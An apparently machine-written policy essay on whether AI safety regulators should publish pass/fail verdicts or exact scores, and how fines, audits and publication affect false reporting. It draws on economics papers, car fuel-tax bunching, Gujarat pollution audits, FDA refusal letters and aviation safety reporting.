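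If the law limits the fine, a regulator can try to make lying less rewarding instead. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, look for the best way to award a prize when the penalty for winning with a false claim is limited. With many candidates, the best rule shortlists everyone who claims a value above a threshold, adds a fraction of the others, and picks a winner from the list at random. Candidates have less to gain from lying because claiming more than the threshold doesn't improve their chances, and honest candidates below it still have some chance. This rule makes the decision itself coarse, as well as anything published about it. An AI regulator could easily treat all scores above a mark alike, but adding a fraction of the others would mean passing unsafe models at random.

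Even a large fine deters nobody if the regulator can't collect it. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* lists three requirements for honest reporting under random checks: a checking frequency that the regulator is bound to, fines that it can enforce and collect, and a reliable way to verify reports. If all three are in place and everyone is honest, nobody pays a fine. An absence of fines therefore doesn't show whether the regulator is deterring false reports or failing to detect them.

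Real checks also make mistakes. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) presents rules that lead people to report their own scores truthfully with little checking, and finds that such rules are much harder to design when the checks are noisy. Heron's score of 83 is uncertain enough that an honest retest could easily come out at 78, below the pass mark of 80. The regulator then couldn't be sure whether the developer had lied or been lucky the first time.

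Suppose the regulator wrongly treats an honest report as false with probability *f*. A developer whose model deserves to pass then earns (1 − *f*)*G* − *fF* on average, so it would rather not apply if *f* is above *G*/(*G* + *F*), which is also the minimum for *p*. With the fine of $1.8 billion, the regulator has to catch only 10 per cent of lies, but it must wrongly punish no more than 10 per cent of honest developers whose models should pass.

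A regulator could also reward accuracy. A *proper scoring rule* pays forecasters so that they expect to earn the most by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that outsiders will break Heron's safeguards within a year. The regulator offers a bonus of 1 and deducts the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a break as 1 and no break as 0. The developer expects to lose 0.21 of the bonus if it forecasts 30 per cent, and 0.25 if it forecasts 10 per cent.

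*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) applies this idea to banks that share warnings about money laundering. Each bank is tempted to understate its risks, because warnings bring it extra compliance work while its competitors share the benefit. The paper's scheme rewards banks later, once investigators have confirmed which payments were illegal. In a simulation of 1.4 million artificial transactions, compulsory sharing without these rewards achieved 56 per cent of the best possible welfare, barely more than the 54 per cent achieved without sharing. Adding the rewards raised this to 87 per cent. Rewards would be harder to use for AI, because the banking scheme pays for itself from the gains on confirmed cases, while an AI regulator would have to fund a bonus large enough to compete with a pass worth $200 million.

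### One hundred developers

What the regulator publishes affects how much a developer can gain by lying. An invented example shows how this interacts with penalties. There are 100 developers, with true safety scores of 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 99.5, and the pass mark is 60. The regulator catches a lie of *d* points with probability *d*/100, and customers believe whatever it publishes. A developer caught lying loses what it gained and pays a penalty of *F*. Making larger lies riskier has precedents in economics. For example, *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) describes a model in which the cost of a false claim grows with its distance from the truth.

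Suppose first that the regulator publishes only "pass" or "fail", and that a pass is worth *G*. A developer that is *d* points short will claim exactly 60 if it lies, because a larger lie would be riskier and earn nothing more. Lying pays if

(1 − *d*/100)*G* − (*d*/100)*F* > 0, which means *d* < 100*G*/(*G* + *F*).

If *F* equals *G*, the 50 developers who miss the pass mark by less than 50 points will lie. If *F* is 4*G*, only the 20 who miss it by less than 20 points will.

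Now suppose that the regulator publishes exact scores instead, and that each point is worth *G*/60 to a developer, so that a score of 60 is worth as much as a pass was before. A lie of *d* points earns, on average,

(1 − *d*/100)(*dG*/60) − (*d*/100)*F*.

This is highest at *d* = 50 − 30*F*/*G*, or at zero if that number is negative. If *F* equals *G*, the best lie adds 20 points. All 100 developers exaggerate, 80 of them by 20 points and the rest by as much as the maximum score of 100 allows. If *F* is 4*G*, they all tell the truth.

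Pass/fail publication thus produces half as many false reports as publishing exact scores when the fine is low, and 20 more when it is high. The result reverses when *F* is five-thirds of *G*. Below that level, every developer gains from exaggerating a published exact score at least slightly, and above it none does. Under pass/fail, a developer half a point short of the mark still gains all of *G* from a lie that the regulator will almost never catch, so only a very large fine deters everyone.

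These results depend heavily on the assumption that larger lies are easier to catch. Suppose instead that the regulator catches every lie with probability 1/4, whatever its size. Under pass/fail, all 60 developers below the mark lie if *F* is less than 3*G*, and none lie if *F* is greater. With exact scores, a liar does best by claiming 100. A developer with a true score of *s* then gains (3/4)(100 − *s*)*G*/60 − *F*/4, which is positive if *s* is below 100 − 20*F*/*G*.

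| What the regulator publishes | Chance of catching a lie | False reports if *F* = *G* | False reports if *F* = 4*G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass/fail** | *d*/100 | 50 | 20 |
| **Exact scores** | *d*/100 | 100 | 0 |
| **Pass/fail** | 1/4 for any lie | 60 | 0 |
| **Exact scores** | 1/4 for any lie | 80 | 20 |

The higher fine reverses the order of the two publication rules. Developers with the worst models then have the most to gain from exact scores, because claiming 100 is no riskier for them than exaggerating slightly. A regulator therefore can't tell whether coarse results will make reports more honest until it knows its fines and which lies it is likely to catch.

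### Paying the people who check

Checking also requires someone who wants to find the lies. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a proposal to make AI companies hire private regulators that would hold them to targets set by the government. In the model, companies race to bring a new AI system to market, and those that skip safety work are faster but risk a disaster. Private regulators choose whether to invest in good tools. In the main version, regulators with good tools catch an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time and slow it to half the speed of a safe one, while the others never catch anyone. Companies can see how good their regulator is before they decide how to behave.

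Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay these regulators. With a *bounty*, a regulator earns money for each unsafe company it catches. With *vigilant* payment, the government pays every regulator in advance but takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. Good tools cost the regulator 1, and the payment is 1.2.

Suppose companies behave safely only when they face a good regulator. Under the bounty, a good regulator then catches nobody and loses 1, while a poor one breaks even. Regulators stop investing, and companies skip safety work again. Under vigilant payment, the good regulator keeps the 1.2 and ends up 0.2 ahead, while the poor one has to give the money back. When Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that copied their more successful peers, the bounty had almost no effect on behaviour. Vigilant payment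 led many regulators to invest, though some still became complacent once companies were behaving well.

The model has the same trade-off between *p* and *F*, so the lower the detection rate, the harsher the punishment must be. Bova and colleagues doubt that governments could shut a powerful company out of the market, so the punishment in their main version only slows the company down. With that punishment, a detection rate of about 60 per cent worked best, because higher rates also stopped companies from taking risks that would have benefited society. With the same detection rate, a government regulator deterred more unsafe behaviour than the private regulators, but it also interfered much more often where speed would have been better for society.

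Companies in this model don't report anything, so it doesn't directly cover false reports. The argument about payment still applies, because an evaluator paid for each lie it exposes would earn nothing from developers it had deterred from lying. Vigilant payment has its own difficulty, because the government must find out what the private regulators missed. That requires independent checks, like those used in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

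### Hidden tests in a simulated market

A regulator might make cheating harder by hiding its test questions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the effect on a market with six AI companies, 51 groups of customers, a regulator, an evaluator, news media and several kinds of investor. In some runs, language models made the decisions for the companies, investors and regulator, and in others fixed rules determined them. Over 40 monthly rounds, the companies divided their budgets between research, safety and product work, and the evaluator published their scores on up to 13 tests.

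Each AI system had six abilities, including coding, reasoning and safety. Customers chose a system partly by its published scores, but their satisfaction depended on what it could really do for them. For each test, Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a company's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the test matched best.

In the runs with language models, replacing public tests with private ones narrowed this gap on 10 of the 13 tests. On the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning, the gap widened in all ten runs. In the runs with fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine tests. The hidden versions weighted the six abilities slightly differently. For example, the public clinical test mostly rewarded knowledge, while the hidden one gave more weight to reasoning, in which the companies had invested heavily.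 Their scores rose although their systems were no more useful to the customers who needed clinical help.

Verification is therefore useful only to the extent that the test measures what the regulator wants to know. The simulation by Dave and colleagues doesn't settle whether pass/fail publication encourages lying, because the evaluator publishes scores in every run and the companies never submit false ones. They leave audits of safety promises and compulsory disclosure to future simulations, and present their results as hypotheses to test on real markets. One run suggests that customers can punish a company sooner than regulators do. After a critical incident, the leading company lost 36 percentage points of market share in one round, and the regulator ordered an audit five rounds later.

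### Outsiders as extra checkers

Supporters of publication can reply that it makes lies easier to catch, because customers, researchers and competitors can check what the regulator publishes. In the example of 100 developers, everyone exaggerates an exact score when *F* equals *G* and the chance of catching a lie is *d*/100. If outside checks made every lie two-thirds more likely to be caught, all 100 developers would tell the truth.

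In the case of Heron's hidden disguise, publication raised the detection probability needed for honesty from 25 to 57 per cent. A regulator that could catch 25 per cent of such lies alone would need outsiders to help it more than double that rate, which may be too much to expect. Outsiders can't test a model before its release or while a company uses it only internally, and they may never hear about an incident that the developer left out of its report.

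Outsiders can check a published score more easily than a bare pass. If the register showed that Heron refused 61 disguised requests, any customer could try 100 similar ones and compare the results. A competitor would have the skill and a motive to do this. If the register shows only "pass", outsiders can partly check the result, but they need to know the pass marks. A researcher who finds that Heron refuses just 30 disguised requests can challenge its pass if she knows that the minimum is 50, but not if the announced rule is "adequate safeguards".

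Some lies would still go undetected under pass/fail publication. Suppose Heron's developer had reported scores of 91 and 76 instead of 83 and 61. Heron would have qualified for unrestricted release, and the developer would have avoided sending the regulator monthly figures on misuse. The register would still show a pass, so a researcher who measured the true scores could not tell from it that the developer had lied.

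## Whether a pass mark invites false reports near the line

In the example of 100 developers, those who lied under pass/fail publication all claimed exactly 60. If the fine were four times the value of a pass, the regulator would receive 20 reports of exactly 60 and none between 40 and 60. Economists call a pile-up of results on the passing side of a line *bunching*.

To measure how a pass mark affects reported results, researchers estimate how many would fall on each side of the line if it didn't matter. The simplest method assumes that two narrow bands, one on each side of the line, would hold about the same number. A more careful method fits a smooth curve to the results further away and uses it to predict the numbers close to the line. If there are more results than expected just on the passing side, the line has probably affected them. Some companies may have lied, while others may have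 improved their products just enough to pass. Somebody has to measure the products again to find out.

### Cars that just escape a tax

The American Gas Guzzler Tax on cars with high fuel consumption rises in steps. Since 1991, makers have paid $4,500 in tax on a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4. Sallee and Slemrod (2010), in *Car Notches*, counted the taxed models from 1991 to 2009 whose ratings were right beside a step, and found 150 on the lower-tax side and 99 on the higher-tax side. If both sides were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times.

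The bunching was heaviest at 22.5 miles per gallon, where the tax stops. A curve fitted to the rest of the distribution predicted that 57 per cent of the cars within one mile per gallon of that line would be above it, but 82 per cent were. Light trucks, which are exempt from the tax, showed no bunching at the same ratings.

Much of this was probably real adjustment. Late in development, when early tests show that a car is close to a step, its maker can fit lighter parts, use low-friction lubricants or add panels that smooth the airflow underneath. Models with higher sales were more likely to be on the cheaper side of a step, as one would expect if each adjustment has a fixed cost. Carmakers could also repeat the official test in hope of a better result, but American rules require them to report every valid test and average the results. A similar rule for AI would stop Heron's developer from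 running five sets of disguised requests and reporting only the best score.

Canada provided a quicker test in March 2007, when it announced a stepped system of taxes and rebates that surprised the industry. Sallee and Slemrod looked at car models that had narrowly missed a better step in 2007 and whose ratings changed the next year. Of these, 26 ended up just past the step and three just short of it.

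Some adjustments change the product but do little for the buyer. Certain manual cars force the driver to shift from first gear to fourth at some speeds. Many people believe carmakers install this feature to reduce the tax, and drivers can buy kits advertised as disabling it. Similarly, Heron's developer could train the model to refuse the kinds of request in the test without making it harder to misuse in other ways. The developer's report would be true, but the pass would be weaker evidence that the model is safe.

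Carmakers also respond to how the government publishes results. Fuel-economy labels show whole numbers, so a car that gets 29.49 miles per gallon is labelled 29 and one that gets 29.50 is labelled 30. Sallee and Slemrod find that carmakers adjust their cars to reach the next whole number, although the rounding on the label doesn't affect the tax. A coarse published result can therefore cause bunching even if no official decision depends on it.

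Publishing more detailed results doesn't prevent false reporting, however. In 2012, after a government audit, Hyundai and Kia acknowledged that they had overstated the fuel economy of 13 models by between one and six miles per gallon. Anything above one mile per gallon is more than a carmaker would need to reach the next whole number. The companies blamed a procedural error, so the case is at best weak evidence that detailed results tempt firms to exaggerate by larger amounts.

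### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on false reports near a pass mark comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers measured the same plants twice. Since 1996, plants that could cause heavy pollution have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and was supposed to measure several pollutants in its air and water.

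No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports, but almost nobody checked the readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while doing one properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered all 473 plants that had to submit such audits in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to a reformed system and 240 stayed under the old one.

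The reform had four parts. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the cost of an honest audit and a small profit. Independent engineers made unannounced *back-checks*, repeating a random 20 per cent of the readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

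Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that only 41 per cent were.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| **Particulate readings at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit, according to auditors** | 73 per cent | 39 per cent |
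| **The same, according to back-checks** | 19 per cent | 14 per cent |
| **Excess of reported over measured compliance, all pollutants** | 29 points | About 5 points |

The back-checks rule out two innocent explanations for the bunching: that plants cleaned up just enough to comply, and that officials set the limit at a level most plants already met. In either case, the engineers would have found the same cluster just under the limit, and they did not. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, so some of the invented readings made plants look dirtier than they were. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just inside the limit was cheaper than measuring a very low one.

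Under the reform, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the drop in false reports.

Plants under the reform also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's, mostly because of lower water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

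The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Once the reports were more accurate, these plants were the most likely to be threatened with closure or loss of electricity. The regulator rarely made such threats over readings less than 1.5 times the limit, but did so in more than 70 per cent of cases when the reading was over ten times the limit.

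The legal limits stayed the same throughout, so a pass mark doesn't have to produce false reports on this scale. This supports the view that checks and penalties matter more than publication. But the experiment didn't test publication, since the regulator received exact readings under both systems. The regulator's penalties also depended on how far a plant exceeded the limit, so its decisions weren't simply pass or fail.

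The experiment can't separate the effects of the reform's parts, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. Accuracy pay may have had an effect of its own, since reported pollution at these plants had been falling but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay began. Auditors under the old system also seemed to be more accurate when an engineer had recently checked one of their plants.

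Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on each other. If nobody had checked their work, auditors could have taken the higher pay without reporting more honestly, and with back-checks alone they would still have been eager to please the plants that hired them. An AI regulator that copied only the back-checks might therefore get a much smaller improvement. The experiment is more relevant to outside evaluators that developers choose and pay than to tests that developers run themselves. Even with outside evaluators, the effect could fade if back-checkers began to collude with them, and the two-year experiment may have been too short to reveal this.

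### A higher mark that allows for cheating

A regulator could design its test to account for false reports instead of trying to stop them. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies a regulator that wants to approve every product above a certain standard and reject the rest. Companies always want approval, and they can secretly make a product look better than it is. Bigger falsifications carry higher expected fines or take more work.

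Suppose the regulator wants to pass models with a true safety score of at least 60 out of 100. A pass is worth $200 million, and each point of exaggeration costs a developer $10 million. If the pass mark is 60, a developer whose model is less than 20 points short gains by lying, so models with true scores above 40 pass.

Now the regulator raises the mark to 80. A developer whose model has a true score of 59.5 would have to spend $205 million to reach it, which isn't worthwhile. One whose model has a true score of 60.5 would spend $195 million and pass. Only models with true scores above 60 now pass, as the regulator wanted.

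Raising the mark from 60 to 80 doesn't make developers more honest. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 developers lie at either mark. At 60 the liars have unsafe models, while at 80 they have safe ones with true scores between 60 and 80. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this *productive falsification*, and prove that the best test must involve it. A regulator that insisted on honest reports from everyone would make worse decisions. But at the higher mark, these developers of safe models have to fake their results to pass, and one with a true score of 60.5 spends nearly as much on faking as the pass is worth.

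If cheating is cheaper, a higher mark may not be enough. At $4 million a point, a developer can afford to exaggerate by 50 points, so the regulator would need a mark of 110 on a scale that ends at 100. The best test then uses chance. In its general form, the regulator picks a mark *m* and approves any model that appears to reach it with probability *p*. A model with a lower score *s* passes with probability

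*p* − *C*(*s*, *m*), or zero if that is negative,

where *C*(*s*, *m*) is the cost of making a score of *s* look like *m*, as a fraction of the value of a pass. In the example, *m* is 100 and *p* is 1. A model with a score of 55 passes 10 per cent of the time, which is worth $20 million on average. Faking a score of 100 would cost $180 million and also leave the developer $20 million ahead, so it has no reason to lie. A plain mark of 100 would have led it to cheat and pass for certain.

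If cheating costs still less, the regulator must sometimes reject models with perfect scores, and if it is free, the test is useless. For example, if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the harm or benefit of a pass is proportional to the score's distance from 60, and cheating costs $1 million a point, then the best test passes a perfect score only 40 per cent of the time.

An AI regulator could raise its pass mark, but it could hardly release unsafe models by lottery. To raise the mark by the right amount, it would have to know how much cheating costs developers. If it thinks inflating a score by one point costs a developer $10 million, but the true figure is $5 million, a mark of 80 will let through models with true scores above 40.

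### Why more than two grades can help

Perez-Richet and Skreta reach a different result when the regulator can detect how much a developer is falsifying. Suppose a developer submits 100 models, 30 safe and 70 unsafe. Approving a safe model does as much good as approving an unsafe one does harm. The developer can disguise unsafe models as safe ones without effort or expense. The regulator can see how many are disguised but not which ones.

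If the test gives only two grades, the developer disguises 30 unsafe models, and 60 models pass. Only half of those 60 are safe, so the regulator is barely willing to approve them and gains nothing overall from the test.

The regulator can do better if it adds a borderline grade. Without any cheating, the test gives these results:

| Grade | Safe models | Unsafe models |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear pass** | 20 | 0 |
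| **Borderline** | 10 | 10 |
| **Fail** | 0 | 60 |

The regulator approves the first two grades, so 40 models pass. If the developer disguises even one model, the borderline group will on average contain more unsafe models than safe ones, and the regulator will reject the whole group. If the developer disguises 30 unsafe models, 20 of them will get a clear pass, but the total will still be 40 approvals, so it gains nothing by cheating.

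In this simplified setting, where every model is either safe or unsafe, the best test has one failing grade and a continuous range of passing grades. It gives the regulator at least half the benefit of perfect information, even if cheating takes no money or effort. The regulator would do better still if it could commit to rejecting every model whenever it detected cheating.

In the model, the extra grades work because the regulator uses them in its decision, and the argument doesn't require customers to see them. A regulator could therefore keep the grades private and publish only "pass" or "fail", as long as developers knew how it would treat each grade.

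### Developers that choose their own tests

Pass/fail tests can come from companies as well as regulators. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, model a company that designs and pays for its own test, then decides whether to pay a certifier to confirm the result. More detailed tests cost more. The company can hide a result but can't falsify it.

They find that the company never chooses a test with more than two outcomes. Suppose a test could give two equally likely good results, after which customers would value the product at 0.7 or 0.9. A cheaper test could combine them into one result, after which customers would value the product at 0.8. The company would earn the same on average and spend less on testing. It has no reason to distinguish between bad results either, because it won't publish them.

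When testing is cheap, the company picks a single threshold, which depends on the certifier's fee. If quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the fee is 0.1, the threshold approaches 0.2 as the cost of testing falls towards zero. The product then passes 80 per cent of the time, and customers value it at 0.6 with a certificate and 0.1 without one. The threshold is based on what is profitable to certify, which may have little to do with what is safe.

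Whitmeyer and Zhang also describe work by Denis Shishkin, who finds that companies choose pass/fail tests even when testing is free, if there is a small chance that the test produces no evidence. Pass/fail results can therefore arise without an official pass mark. A regulator that wants detailed results may have to require detailed tests, because developers would otherwise have little reason to run them.

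Making the testing process public could discourage testing if the tests are voluntary. Whitmeyer and Zhang find that a company runs no tests when customers can see which ones it runs, because good and bad results would balance out on average and testing would only cost it money. When customers can't see the tests, the company is tempted to run one in secret and certify a good result, so customers learn something. This argument doesn't apply to a regulator that can make testing compulsory.

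### Too few models to count

Bunching would be very hard to detect among frontier AI models. Suppose ten models scored very close to a pass mark, six just above it and four just below, the same proportion as in the American car data. A fair coin gives at least six heads in ten tosses 38 per cent of the time, so this split would be no evidence of bunching. At the same proportion, about 80 models would have to score that close to the mark to meet the usual standard of statistical evidence. Britain's trends report pooled results from only a little over 30 models across the whole range of scores. Developers also change their models, and evaluators change their tests, too often for anyone to combine many years of results as Sallee and Slemrod did.

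China is a possible exception, because it has approved hundreds of services and its pass marks are numerical. Officials could check whether unusually many companies report that just over 90 per cent of their model's answers were acceptable. Outsiders can't check this because the public list contains no scores. A cluster just above the pass mark could come from false reports, or from companies adjusting their models until they pass. To tell which, officials would have to retest some of the models with fresh questions, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. Retesting also works with very few models, because each retest compares one developer's report with a new measurement of the same model.

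## Whether firms stay truthful when the regulator keeps results to itself

Officials who retest a model find out whether the developer's report was accurate. If the register shows only "pass", customers have to depend on what the developer chooses to tell them. Prescott's argument for keeping bank ratings secret is only about what firms tell the regulator. Better evidence exists about what firms tell everyone else, mostly from American drug regulation.

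### Refusals that only the company could read

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends its trial data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA can't approve the drug in its current form, it sends the company a *complete response letter*, which lists the problems and may recommend ways to fix them. The agency has long published its approvals, but until 2025 it treated letters about unapproved drugs as confidential. According to the law firm Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), this left companies considerable discretion in what they told investors about a refusal.

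Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA, who could read the letters, measured how companies used that discretion. Their study, published in the BMJ in 2015, covered 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013. Of these, 48 concerned applications for conventional drugs and 13 concerned applications for biologics, which are medicines such as vaccines and antibodies (Karst and Torrente, 2015, *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*). Lurie and colleagues split each letter into separate statements of what was wrong, then looked for each statement in the company's press release.

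For 11 of the 61 letters (18 per cent), the company issued no press release. For another 13 (21 per cent), the release gave none of the FDA's reasons. Overall, the releases matched 93 of the FDA's 687 statements (14 per cent), according to *FDA researchers make case for more transparency*, published by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation.

That figure probably overstates how much companies were trying to hide. They disclosed 30 of 191 statements about whether the drug worked (16 per cent), 22 of 150 about whether it was safe (15 per cent) and 41 of 346 about everything else, such as manufacturing (12 per cent). If companies had been concealing the most damaging points, they should have disclosed a larger share of the routine ones. Some of the gap may exist because the letters are long and technical and the press releases are short.

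Some of the other omissions are hard to excuse as brevity. In 32 of the letters, the FDA asked for a new clinical trial, which can delay a drug for years, and about 40 per cent of the companies concerned left this request out of their press releases. In seven letters, the FDA reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned this.

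Lurie told Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) that the companies' statements were typically accurate but incomplete. They behaved like a developer that announces "Heron passed the government's safety tests" and leaves out the score of 61.

FDA staff later found even less disclosure at an earlier stage, when the agency can refuse to review an application that has obvious gaps. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, examined 103 refusal letters. Companies disclosed receiving 16 of them and revealed 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons for refusal, or 5 per cent.

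In both studies, FDA employees judged how fully companies had reported the FDA's own views, and the agency had an interest in the answer. Karst and Torrente, who write for a drug-law blog, presented Lurie's study as the next step in an FDA campaign to release the letters. Still, the main findings are counts that anyone with the letters could check. Doshi (2015) pointed out in *The many problems of the research enterprise* that no company in Lurie's sample had published its letter, so outsiders could not check the counts in 2015.

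### The letters become public

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing the letters. Bausch+Lomb objected that they could reveal confidential details of trial design, while GSK gave the idea qualified support. The agency didn't act on the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, also favoured publication at first but decided against it. *An Incomplete Response*, a column in Life Science Leader by the head of an advocacy group, quotes him as explaining that the obstacle was the staff time needed to redact the letters, and "never industry objections".

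In July 2025 the FDA put online more than 200 letters about drugs it had since approved. *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) notes that most of them were already public in the approval files. The larger change came in September, when the FDA released 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly. It removes trade secrets from the letters but leaves in the company's name. One of its stated aims was to make sure companies give investors complete information.

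In roughly two dozen cases, these letters revealed an application that the public hadn't known about, according to *FDA releasing CRLs for unapproved drugs and biologics* (Jungman, 2025). Previously, the company could have fixed the problems and applied again without anyone outside noticing. Jungman also questions whether the releases comply with an FDA regulation that forbids the agency to disclose an unapproved application's existence.

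The FDA has since paused and resumed publication. An unnamed drug company petitioned it in April 2026 to give companies notice and a chance to propose redactions. The agency stopped publishing that month but didn't confirm the pause until July, Fierce Biotech reported. Days later it posted 14 more letters, the latest about a refusal that the applicant had announced the same day. IntuitionLabs counted 458 letters in the FDA's database as of 13 August. The agency has asked Congress for explicit authority to publish and is working on its own rule.

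On 12 November, Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported signs that the FDA had again paused publication of its complete response letters, which it sends when it refuses a drug. If there was a pause, it was short or had exceptions. The FDA refused a lung cancer drug from Summit Therapeutics on 13 November and a cell therapy from Capricor about a week later, and Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, found both letters on the agency's website by 2 December.

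For much of 2026, a company that applied to the FDA couldn't be sure whether a refusal would become public. Publication can be part of the outcome a firm cares about, so the FDA's rule was partly unclear even where its scientific standards were clear. The European Medicines Agency is more predictable. It usually publishes an assessment or a set of questions and answers when it refuses a drug or a company withdraws one, according to Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*.

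### Whether company announcements improved

When the regulator publishes its letters, readers can compare them with the company's press releases. Debevoise expects investors to cite discrepancies between the two in lawsuits and advises companies to assume that every letter will become public. Hobbs gives drug companies the same advice.

When a regulator publishes its findings later, they can cast doubt on what a company has said publicly, as happened to Corcept Therapeutics. On 30 December 2025, the FDA refused Corcept's drug for Cushing's syndrome, a hormonal disorder. The next day the chief executive said that the company was "surprised and disappointed". Four weeks later the FDA published its refusal letter, in which it said it had raised concerns about the trials "on several occasions" and had told Corcept to expect significant problems if it applied, according to Fierce Biotech's *Corcept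 submitted lead asset for approval despite FDA flagging risk*.

Corcept had also announced that the FDA acknowledged "confirmatory evidence" from a second trial. In its letter, the FDA noted that this trial had missed its main goal. Corcept had then analysed a subgroup of the patients, and the FDA considered the result unreliable. However, Corcept did disclose the central point in its announcement, that the FDA wanted more evidence that the drug worked.

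Corcept's shares had roughly halved after the refusal, and they fell by up to 16 per cent more after the FDA published the letter. Bloomberg Government's *Corcept Investor Sues Over High Cortisol Drug’s FDA Rejection* (2026) reports that a pension fund sued in February, alleging that Corcept had overstated its evidence to investors while the FDA was repeatedly raising concerns. The FDA had announced almost four months before the refusal that it would publish such letters promptly, so the prospect of exposure didn't stop Corcept from saying it was surprised, but publication did let investors learn about the warnings within a month.

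Other companies seem to have become more open. Disc Medicine published its refusal letter alongside its announcement in February 2026. In BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, the financial analyst Ritu Baral recalled a company that kept insisting it didn't understand what the FDA wanted, back when letters were secret. When she obtained the letter and the minutes of the company's meetings with the agency, she found the FDA had been clear and consistent. She believes companies now disclose more, but she hasn't seen a formal quantitative analysis.

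Researchers could produce one by repeating Lurie's comparison using the letters issued since September 2025. The pause from April to July 2026 may not be a clean control period, because companies may have gone on expecting publication until officials confirmed that it had stopped. Redactions would also limit the comparison, since the FDA often blacks out much of what it wrote about manufacturing.

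Pass/fail publication of AI tests would put customers in about the same position as drug investors before 2025. They would know only the verdict and whatever the developer added to it. Judging by the evidence from drugs, most of what the developer added would probably be true, but the developer would leave out most of the regulator's concerns. California's published risk summaries only partly fill that gap, because readers have no official findings to compare them with.

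### Candour in meetings with the FDA

Prescott's argument implies that companies will become more guarded with the FDA now that it publishes its refusals, and the drug industry's lawyers say this has started. When asked at a conference in June 2026 whether publication had changed how companies deal with the agency, Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, said she was already seeing "a lot of retrenchment" from the open discussions that companies used to have with the FDA about their applications. Eglovitch (2026), in *Expert*, reports that companies now worry more about what the minutes of these meetings will contain. Temkin fears that the FDA could publish other parts of an application next.

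This is one lawyer's impression, and she argued at the same event that the policy breaks the law. The minutes also remain private, so companies are reacting to what the FDA might do later. But her account fits the theory, and a policy that officials start and stop without notice gives companies some reason for caution. The regulator's candour could change too. Steven Grossman, a consultant quoted by BioSpace, expects companies to change how they write applications and the FDA to change how it writes letters, with both adapting within about two years.

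The FDA can do without some frankness from companies because it has their trial data and can analyze the results itself. It did so for Corcept's subgroup and found no statistically significant benefit. If companies became guarded, the FDA might learn less about their plans and doubts, but an AI regulator that relies on a developer's description of its red-teaming would lose much more.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

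Aviation has the best-known system of confidential safety reports. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way to warn TWA's.

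The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a safety reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that licensed them and could suspend them. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, describes what happened and puts her name on a separate strip of the form. NASA's analysts may call her with questions. They then remove the details that identify her and return the strip as proof that she filed a report. The FAA can't use the report to punish her. If it learns of the mistake some other way, it can still find that she broke a rule. But it waives the fine or suspension if she reported within ten days, the violation was unintentional,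 and she has had no other violation in the previous five years. Reports of accidents and crimes aren't protected, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

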